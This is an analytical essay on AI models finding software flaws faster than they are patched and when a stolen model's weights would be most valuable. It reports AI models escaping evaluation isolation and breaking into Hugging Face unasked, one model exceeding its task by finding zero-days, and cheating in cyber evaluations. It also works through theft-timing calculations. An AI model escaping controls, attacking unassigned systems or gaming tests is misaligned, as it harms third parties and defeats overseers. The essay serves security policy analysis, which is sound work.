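# When AI finds software vulnerabilities faster than they are patched, and what a stolen model would then be worth

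## Background: software flaws, fixes and stolen model weights

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow, such as hand over private files or run a stranger's commands. Most large programs contain some. For decades, finding the serious ones took skilled people a long time, which limited attackers as much as defenders. AI models have now removed much of that limit. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

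A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities is worth stealing. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it if they have enough computing power. One argument holds that the timing of the theft matters a great deal. On this view, a thief who steals a model soon after flaws start being found faster than they are fixed gains a temporary advantage over every system still waiting for its fixes, but one who steals an equally good model some years later gains much less.

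### The life of a flaw

In a typical hypothetical case, a programmer working on a free image-decoding library writes a routine that copies incoming data into a block of memory, but forgets to check that the data will fit. Ordinary images work, so nobody notices. A browser company and a maker of hospital scanners build the library into their products. The mistake is now part of the stock of vulnerabilities, meaning all exploitable flaws in software in use, whether or not anyone knows of them. New code, updates and changed configurations keep adding flaws to the stock, a process security writers call replenishment.

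Years may pass before anyone finds the flaw. If an attacker finds it first and builds an exploit (a method or program that makes use of a vulnerability), the attacker has a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the vendor has issued a fix. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, uses the term more narrowly, for flaws that the vendor and the wider security community have not yet identified or mitigated. The broader sense is more useful for a question about timing, because a flaw that is waiting for the vendor's fix is as open to attack as one that nobody has reported.

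If a defender finds the flaw first, the defender tells the library's maintainers, who must confirm the problem, write a fix and release it. Until they do, the flaw is part of the backlog, meaning the flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed. The AI developer Anthropic publishes a running count of flaws at each stage of its own search of open-source software. It runs this search with its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, and to its knowledge maintainers had released fixes for 629, about one in eight. That fraction will change, because some of the reports were only days old, and 3,225 of the 5,087 had skipped the outside check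 and may include false alarms. The process is slowed first by the human review needed before flaws are reported, and then by the time maintainers need to fix them.

Once the maintainers release their fix, the flaw becomes an n-day, a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix available, that remains open on systems not yet updated. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, pointed out that a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update, and that a fix may have to pass through several companies before it reaches them. Willis calls the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap", when the original supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its code have not yet put it into their products. In the invented case, the browser company might ship the corrected library within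 days, while the scanner maker takes half a year and the hospital waits even longer to install it. The flaw would then remain open on the scanner long after it was closed on a laptop in the same building. To shorten the upstream delay, Project Zero began in July 2025 to announce flaws within about a week of reporting them, naming the affected product but giving no technical details, so that downstream companies could prepare.

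Releasing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old code with the new. Turning that comparison into an exploit used to take skilled work, but with AI help it is now so quick that Silvanovich treats immediate exploitation after a patch as a reasonable, if imperfect, model of attackers' behaviour. A fix therefore protects people who install it immediately but temporarily leaves everyone else at greater risk than before.

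### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in another party's software can warn users by publishing it immediately, but this also helps attackers. Keeping quiet lets the vendor delay the repair indefinitely. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor a deadline, and publishes when the deadline passes, whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

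The usual deadline has been 90 days. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero waited 30 days after a vendor released a patch within the deadline before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the update. If the patch came out on day 47, Project Zero published on day 77. Vendors had only seven days to fix a flaw that attackers were already using. Some finders set no deadline. OpenAI, for example, declines to commit to strict timelines in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and says it will usually publish only with the vendor's consent.

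Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out and then rejects the two assumptions behind the ninety-day embargo: that fixes move at human speed, and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The second assumption depends on the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws known to one party that another party finds independently within a given time. An embargo keeps a flaw secret and adds little risk for users when this rate is low, but when it is high, an attacker may well have the same flaw while the vendor works through its queue. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure.

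Both organisations have cut their deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026 and will move to a flat 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It is phasing in the cuts because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that vendors with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying.

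Anthropic and Silvanovich disagree about what to do once a patch is out. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company still generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to update. Silvanovich argues that such a wait no longer means much and can create a false sense of secrecy. If attackers can reconstruct a flaw from its patch almost at once, Silvanovich has the stronger argument, and the wait holds back only attackers who lack a good model.

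### What a thief of weights gets

Customers of an AI company normally don't have access to the model's weights. They send requests to the company's computers, and the company can train the model to refuse some of them, watch for abuse and close accounts. These controls matter in security work because defenders and attackers can make the same request. Anthropic, for instance, runs a verification programme that adjusts Claude's safeguards for security professionals doing legitimate defensive work.

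The developer can't monitor a copy that a thief runs privately. The copy will still refuse some requests, because the developer trained those refusals into the weights, but further training can remove them. RAND concluded that a thief could easily abuse a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring" and would need only two things besides the weights. The first is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The second is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from them. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developer can't recall a model once it has leaked, and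 by RAND's count this had already happened to one leading model, or arguably two, by 2024.

RAND's two prerequisites are enough to run the model, but breaking into other people's systems takes more. Searching many large programs uses far more tokens than a conversation does, so the computing bill grows. The thief also needs software that lets the model read code, run tests and keep track of what it has tried, operators who can pick out the useful results and carry an intrusion through, and reachable targets that run the flawed software and hold something worth taking. The thief does have one advantage over a defender. Anthropic names independent human review as the step that limits how many flaws it discloses, although some of its reports skip that check. A thief can just test the candidates and keep the few that work.

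A stolen model also stays as it was when it was taken unless the thief can develop it further, so it falls behind as other models improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, contrasts stolen weights, which give "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research, with stolen training methods. A training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve successive generations of models.

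For that reason, the best time to steal a model may be before its release. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that the theft of internal models poses a greater risk to the United States than the focus on public models suggests, and that stolen models could help Chinese hackers find zero-days. While a developer keeps a model in-house or shares it only with chosen defenders, defenders have a head start because attackers lack the model's abilities. A theft ends that head start over at least one attacker, possibly without the defenders knowing.

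### Who might attempt a theft

RAND sorted potential thieves of model weights into five categories by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same categories in 2026.

| Category | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
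| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but better access |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each category has a matching security level, so a developer at level 3 can probably stop attacks in categories 1 to 3. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against category 5, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. RAND based this on interviews with about thirty experts, who agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no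 system could ever seriously hinder a category 5 operation.

The leading developers seem to be some way from the top of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3. If so, they can keep out most criminals but may not keep out a capable state.

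A successful thief is therefore most likely to be a state, which makes it less likely that the theft would transform what the thief can do. RAND assumes that attackers at this level already have large numbers of zero-days and methods that may be years ahead of public knowledge. Such attackers may have the least need for a stolen model to find flaws, though even a well-supplied agency might want to find many more of them, and faster.

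### The argument in four steps

The case for a temporary advantage runs as follows.

1. AI models pass a threshold of ability in finding and exploiting flaws.
2. A large stock of flaws, left over from the years when finding them was expensive, becomes cheap to find.
3. Repair lags behind discovery, so for some time many of these flaws stay open on running systems.
4. A thief who takes a model's weights during that interval can get into systems that a later thief, with an equally good model for its day, would find closed.

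Under three rival views, the first step holds but a later one fails. Under one of them, the step that fails is step 3. Defenders have the model before any thief does, and on this view they use that head start to find and fix the important flaws, so even a thief who acts quickly is left with less important ones.

The comparison in step 4 is wrong on the view that flaws never run out. Programmers and their AI tools keep writing flawed code, and if they add flaws as fast as others are fixed, the later thief gains as much as the early one. The comparison is also wrong on the view that theft adds little, because neither thief gains much that was not already available. Attackers can use open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, or break in without a stolen model through n-days that owners have not patched.

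These views would lead a developer to spend its security budget differently. If flaws never run out, the weights need as much protection in ten years as they do today. If defenders get ahead of attackers, or stealing the weights would help attackers little, then cyberattack is a weaker reason to protect them in any year. Only the four-step argument makes protection most important right after the threshold, but RAND estimates that defences against the most capable states might take five years to build, so that period could begin and end before they exist.

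## The threshold: how it is defined and what models can now do

The four-step argument counts time from a threshold, but writers on AI and hacking use that word for two different events. A capability threshold is a level of cyber ability, named in a developer's safety rules, that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer can announce the date when a model passes it. The rate threshold is the point at which people and their models find valid flaws faster than anyone can fix them. It concerns all software in use, so no single organisation can observe it directly.

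Either event can happen without the other. A developer could keep a model that is very good at hacking on one locked machine, and the number of unpatched flaws would stay the same. A mediocre model that can't write exploits could still produce more valid reports than maintainers could handle if enough people ran it. A thief who hopes to profit from good timing needs both a model that can turn flaws into break-ins and many unpatched flaws at the time of the theft.

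### What the developers' rules require

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out OpenAI's rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical.

A model is rated High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with fairly good defences, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

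A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI requires a High model to be protected against theft and misuse, and also against the model's own misbehaviour if the company uses it widely in-house. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. The security controls matter most for theft because they protect the weights. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model in August 2026, it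 strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet the new controls.

The line between High and Critical is less clear than the labels suggest. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI explained High as the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. So even a High model can be dangerous to a well-defended target. Critical also requires a model to work against "many" systems and without human operators. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or how to measure whether one is "hardened", so the rating depends on expert judgement inside the company. The rules may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a revision was under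 way, but two weeks later OpenAI still applied the Critical conditions in the same words.

Google DeepMind organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around Critical Capability Levels, which it sharpened in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). In that version, a model reached the cyber level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected damage on a severe scale. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judged the update an improvement but objected that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The same objection applies to OpenAI's ratings.

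In 2025, Anthropic assessed each new model's hacking skills, but its Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold at which those skills would trigger safeguards.

A model could therefore reach one company's threshold but not another's. For example, a model that made mediocre criminals much more destructive but needed their guidance at every step might reach Google DeepMind's 2025 level while staying well below OpenAI's Critical level. None of these definitions includes the number of flaws found or how quickly they are fixed.

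### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Finding a flaw is only part of an attacker's work. In the invented case of the image library, a model that detects the missing length check has found a flaw that could crash the program. To exploit it, an attacker must turn the crash into control, despite operating system protections designed to prevent that. Modern browsers also run web pages in a sandbox, a sealed-off area with little access to the rest of the computer, so the attacker often has to chain several flaws together. A defender can report the flaw without doing most of this work, so a model that finds flaws but can't exploit them is worth a good deal more to defenders than to thieves.

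Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, could do both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

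OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Digital Today gives average success rates on the hardest exercises of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, which are too close to rank the two models confidently. GPT-5.5 also solved a reverse-engineering task (working out what a program does without its source code) in under eleven minutes, while a human expert might need about twelve hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, several developers will have a model worth stealing at about the same time, and a thief can target the one with the weakest protection for its weights.

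ExploitBench is a narrower test. It measures whether a model can build a working exploit for a known flaw, which is the skill an attacker needs during the patch gap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% for the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data (contamination), so it built a newer version of the test from 20 high-severity flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

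Some of the drop presumably reflects contamination, though the newer flaws may also be harder. The lower score better indicates what a thief would gain, since a thief would mostly want to attack flaws that are new to the model. It is still a high score for serious, recent flaws in heavily scrutinised software. While working on these tasks, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, although its task was only to exploit flaws that were already public. OpenAI ran these tests with the access it gives to vetted defenders, so ordinary customers would see weaker results.

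OpenAI then had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and chained them so that opening a single file was enough to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared Astra the first model to meet its Critical threshold. OpenAI had deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity only in February of that year.

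These results show great depth of skill but are weaker evidence of breadth. OpenAI described successes against one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine, while the first Critical condition requires "many" critical systems. Results were more mixed when Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, set tasks on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the challenges rated Easy, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither solved a challenge in the top category, Elite. Astra still failed most of the Medium and Hard tasks, so its Critical rating doesn't mean that it can break any system.

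### Simulated company networks

An exploit gives an attacker a foothold on one machine. Taking over a company's network can require dozens of further steps, such as mapping the network, collecting passwords and moving between machines, and a mistake at any step can end the attempt. AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well models can carry out such attacks without human help.

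The Last Ones was the first of these ranges that any model finished. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it.

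| Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small company, weak defences | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control systems | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
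| Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

Zero Energy, the last network in the table, was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, which contained a weak path for the models to find, Zero Energy had none that its builders knew of, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for managing its office, administrative and research accounts. Each model began on a machine connected to the network, had no login for the company's systems, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research computers.

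To attack AISI's hardened cyber range, the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the hardened range "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

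The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released a little over two months earlier, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, so the cost of the same result fell by about 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost roughly a quarter of a cent per thousand tokens, which is within the half a cent that RAND estimated in 2024 for someone running a stolen model. At these prices, even a small criminal group could easily afford the computing power for a single intrusion.

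AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results relate mainly to the second Critical condition, which concerns new strategies against hardened targets. They do not establish how many real products the models could break.

### What the tests leave out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy runs, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. This makes the test more relevant to theft, since a model without safeguards is close to what a thief would have.

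Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. A router configuration mistake let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation. The machines' latest updates dated from before September 2026. That may be realistic, given how long organisations take to install fixes, but nobody has shown the same result on a fully updated network.

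The most important omission is human defenders. Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but no security team watched for alerts, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion. On the earlier ranges, AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. A model in those conditions can try one thing after another for fifteen hours without needing to avoid detection. A competent security team might disconnect a machine after one suspicious login. But many organisations have no such team, and a five-hour intrusion could start and finish overnight.

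Real networks are also messier. AISI notes that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage their accounts and security, while Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own machines and had no real users or old systems. It is unclear whether these differences make real networks easier or harder for a model to attack. An unfamiliar cloud service might confuse a model, but forgotten servers and reused passwords are weaknesses attackers look for.

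Earlier in 2026, during an internal cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and Astra was not among them. This accident is some evidence that even models less capable than Astra could sometimes break into a real company that nobody had prepared as a target, though one incident can't show how often they would succeed.

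The tests also involve one target at a time, whereas a thief who wanted to exploit a temporary glut of unpatched flaws would attack many. The computing would be affordable. A thousand runs at $168 each would cost $168,000, although real networks are larger than Zero Energy and would probably cost more to attack. Keeping access to each network and sorting through the stolen data would be harder, and each additional victim would be another chance for someone to notice. If one victim works out which zero-day the attacker used, the vendor can fix it for everybody. No published test measures how well a model, or a team of people with a model, would manage such a campaign.

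Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a model may reach the right answer without using the skill being tested. It also found that raising the limit on computing raises measured ability, so a model may fail a test only because the limit was too low. Better software around the model or a human steering it could also improve the Zero Energy results.

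Test results go out of date quickly. AISI estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Live defenders and messy networks are good reasons to doubt that a model can do something today, but much weaker reasons to expect that models still won't be able to do it in a year.

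### Why ability alone does not settle the rate

By December 2026, a model had passed a capability threshold under OpenAI's own rules, and a government tester had backed the rating. The evidence for that rating includes almost no data on the separate rate threshold, which concerns whether flaws are found faster than they are fixed. ExploitBench starts from known flaws, so even a perfect score adds nothing to the number discovered. A run on Zero Energy succeeds or fails against one network, and success may depend partly on how the network's builders configured it. A configuration mistake at one company exposes only that company, whereas a flaw in a widely used product exposes every customer until they update. To measure whether discovery is outrunning repair, someone would need to count the new, valid flaws found each month across software in use and compare that with the number fixed.

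Both of those numbers depend on decisions that have little to do with a model's skill. At Astra's launch, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and later extend it to more defenders. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A capable model that few people can use to search software will find fewer flaws than a weaker one available to everybody. Vendors can also use the same models to write and test fixes, which raises the rate of repair.

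OpenAI holds that a model can pass the capability threshold while defenders are ahead. It calls the present a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it supplies the models defenders would use, but the view is coherent. If defenders get the model first and fix the flaws it finds, the model could be better at exploiting flaws than earlier ones while fewer flaws remain unpatched.

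The events could also come in the opposite order, with a model overloading the people who repair software well before it can reliably break into a hardened company. Anthropic's search of open-source software suggests this. Most of the flaws it reported were still unfixed in November 2026, yet Mythos Preview, one of the models used in the search, could in April complete an attack on even a weakly defended network in only three tries out of ten. This evidence comes from one company's programme, and much of the delay is due to volunteer maintainers' limited time.

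A stolen model's value to a thief depends partly on whether discovery outruns repair before or after models become good at exploiting flaws. If discovery outruns repair first, unfixed flaws pile up while few attackers can use them, and whoever steals the first model that exploits flaws reliably will have many to attack. If strong exploitation comes first and only defenders have it for a while, the thief will have fewer flaws left to attack.

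## The case for a one-time window just after the threshold

The case for a window assumes that, before the theft, vulnerabilities are already being found faster than they are patched. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Anthropic has described a dangerous interval between finding flaws and fixing them, the blogger Dave Banerjee has described the value of stealing a model before its release, and several papers from 2026 contain parts of the mathematics. Combining these leads to the claim that the date of a theft matters.

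### Where the pieces come from

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic warned of a dangerous "interim period" in which people find software flaws quickly but patch them slowly. This May progress report covers the programme that gave selected defenders early access to the Mythos Preview model. In about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that the limit on software security had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. It expects developers eventually to use such models to catch flaws before releasing software, and hacking to become much less common.

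Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software shows how slow patching can be, and by May some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports. But companies using a weaker, publicly available Claude model had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. The interim could therefore be short for some software and long for the rest. We can't use the May figures to test the forecast that it will end at all.

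Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, described the restricted release as an attempt to close this window as fast as possible. Anthropic wrote that the programme gives important defenders an "asymmetric advantage" and that many companies would soon have equally capable models. Both were writing about the spread of such models, and neither applied the argument to theft.

Banerjee also sees "decent value" in stealing a model that isn't yet public, but for a different reason. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a country behind in AI could use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research and perhaps overtake the leader. If the model doesn't help with that, it may not be worth much. Applying the point to cyberattack therefore extends Banerjee's argument. Banerjee also remarks in passing that developers would probably tighten security after a theft, so a thief might get only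 one chance, though Banerjee suspects thieves will get many. A thief with only one chance would have a strong reason to choose the date carefully.

The Next Web came closest to combining the two ideas. It pointed out that patching was lagging behind discovery while adversaries with no interest in patching had, or would soon have, access to the same class of model. It focused on distillation, in which a rival sends a model thousands of queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Stealing the weights would give a thief the original model immediately, instead of an approximation that takes time to produce.

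To explain why the number of open flaws should be highest near the threshold and much lower later, we also need a model of how flaws accumulate and disappear.

### Stock, backlog and critical acceleration

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats flaws as work passing through a queue. Each computer system in an organisation has some number of undiscovered flaws, U, and a backlog, B, which together make up the stock. The undiscovered part changes as follows:

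change in U = flaws introduced − flaws discovered − flaws removed without discovery

The last term covers cases such as retiring an old program along with whatever was wrong with it. Discovery is proportional to U, because a search turns up more when there is more to find. Faghani multiplies the ordinary rate of discovery by an acceleration factor, k, which is 1 without AI and 10 if AI makes discovery ten times as fast. Some findings are false alarms or not worth acting on. The rest join the backlog:

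change in B = valid findings − repairs

Repairs can't exceed a fixed capacity, so the backlog starts to grow once AI pushes valid findings above it. This happens at the critical acceleration:

critical k = repair capacity ÷ ordinary flow of valid findings

An organisation that normally receives 50 valid findings a month and could fix 150 can keep up with a threefold increase. That is its rate threshold, and other organisations will reach theirs at different times.

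As searchers use up the undiscovered flaws, the ordinary flow of findings shrinks, so the critical acceleration rises. A model that overwhelms the repair staff in its first year may be easy to keep up with in its fifth, even if it works just as fast. Faghani distinguishes a temporary shock, while AI finds a large stock of old flaws, from a permanent flow of findings that depends on how many new flaws people introduce. The argument for a one-time window holds only if the shock is much larger than the permanent flow.

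In Faghani's model, overload also leaves dangerous flaws waiting behind trivial ones, because findings arrive faster than staff can assess them. Attackers may also build exploits faster. Faghani measures the exposure from a flaw as the time defenders take to fix it minus the time attackers take to develop a reliable exploit. If a fix takes 60 days and an exploit takes 45, attackers have 15 days to use the exploit. If AI cuts exploit development to 5 days, they have 55 days, even though defenders work as fast as before.

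Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with acceleration factors from 1 to 10. The systems were linked at random, in "small-world" networks with short paths between systems, or in "scale-free" networks where a few hubs have most of the links. Faghani averaged 24 runs for each combination. When discovery was faster, backlogs were larger, more systems were compromised by the end, and attackers took a fifth of the systems, weighted by importance, sooner. The damage was worse in the small-world and scale-free networks, where a break-in can spread through short paths and hubs.

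Faghani also compared defences for the scale-free network at eightfold acceleration. The risk score was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with the connections between systems weakened by 60%, and 0.623 with both. Faster repair did much better than separating systems in this comparison, although Faghani's abstract suggests that separation can work better in networks built around hubs. The invented settings were harsh, since even with doubled repair capacity attackers took a fifth of the weighted systems after about 2.4 of the 70 steps.

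Faghani presents the results as a check on how the model behaves, not as a measurement of real risk. The simulation compares different speeds of discovery but doesn't vary when a thief arrives. Following a single pool of flaws through time helps to compare arrival dates.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a body of software contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and programmers add 100 a year. Ordinary searching finds 10% of the undiscovered flaws each year, which is also 100, so the number undiscovered stays at 1,000. Maintainers can fix 300 a year and have no backlog. Assume also that every finding is valid, that all flaws are equally serious and equally hard to find, and that maintainers work at full capacity whenever any flaws are waiting to be fixed.

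The critical acceleration is 300 divided by 100, or 3. If defenders get a model that makes discovery 20 times as fast, findings initially arrive at 2,000 a year and the backlog grows quickly. After t years the number of undiscovered flaws is 50 + 950e^(−2t), which falls to 150 after about 1.1 years. By then findings have slowed to 300 a year, which the maintainers can handle, so the backlog peaks near 625. It clears after about 4.75 years. Around 50 undiscovered flaws remain, because at that level the model finds flaws as fast as programmers add them, at 100 a year.

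While there is a backlog, the total number of unfixed flaws falls by 200 a year (300 fixed minus 100 added), no matter how fast flaws are discovered. With a 100-fold acceleration, the backlog would peak at about 890 in under five months and take slightly longer to clear, about 4.95 years. A better search tool moves flaws from the undiscovered pool to the backlog, but they stay open to attack until somebody fixes them.

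The length of the window therefore depends mainly on how many more flaws maintainers fix each year than programmers add. If maintainers could fix 500 a year instead of 300, the backlog would clear in about 2.35 years. If they fixed 300 a year and programmers added at least that many, it would never clear. This possibility is the basis for the view that flaws never run out.

### What a thief could find at each date

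Suppose a thief steals the same 20-fold model and searches with it for four months. Under the assumptions above, the thief has about a 49% chance of finding any given flaw that is open on the day of the theft. For simplicity, the table leaves out flaws that programmers add or maintainers fix during those four months.

| Date of the theft | Undiscovered flaws | Backlog | Total unfixed | Thief finds in four months |
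|---|---|---|---|---|
| When defenders start using the model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | About 490 |
| 1.1 years later, at the backlog's peak | 150 | 625 | 775 | About 380 |
| 3 years later | 52 | 348 | 400 | About 195 |
| 4.75 years later, when the backlog clears | 50 | 0 | 50 | About 24 |

Without the model, an attacker searching at the ordinary rate would find about 33 flaws in the first four months. The early theft therefore lets the attacker find more than 450 additional flaws, and the late one barely 20.

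At the backlog's peak, defenders already know about four in five of the unfixed flaws. That knowledge doesn't by itself hinder the thief, but defenders can sometimes use it to switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks while they wait for the fix.

A later thief would probably steal a better model, but that would help only a little. Even a perfect model can't find more than the 50 flaws in the software, plus any that programmers add during the search.

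Stealing a model too early is also a poor choice. A thief who took one with only a threefold acceleration, right at the critical level, would find about 95 flaws in four months. The copy would soon be outdated, and the theft might prompt the developer to protect its next model better. In this example, the best time to steal is when a developer has finished the 20-fold model but defenders have barely started using it, if at all. Banerjee's point about unreleased models applies well here.

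*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic paper on release dates, supports this part of the case. It models an AI developer that chooses how long to give defenders sole access to a new model. Because repairing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it, defenders in the game benefit from having a better model than the attackers, but gain almost nothing when both sides improve together. In the game, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days. This cut the frequency of attacks to 0.27 per round, from 0.34 with immediate public release.

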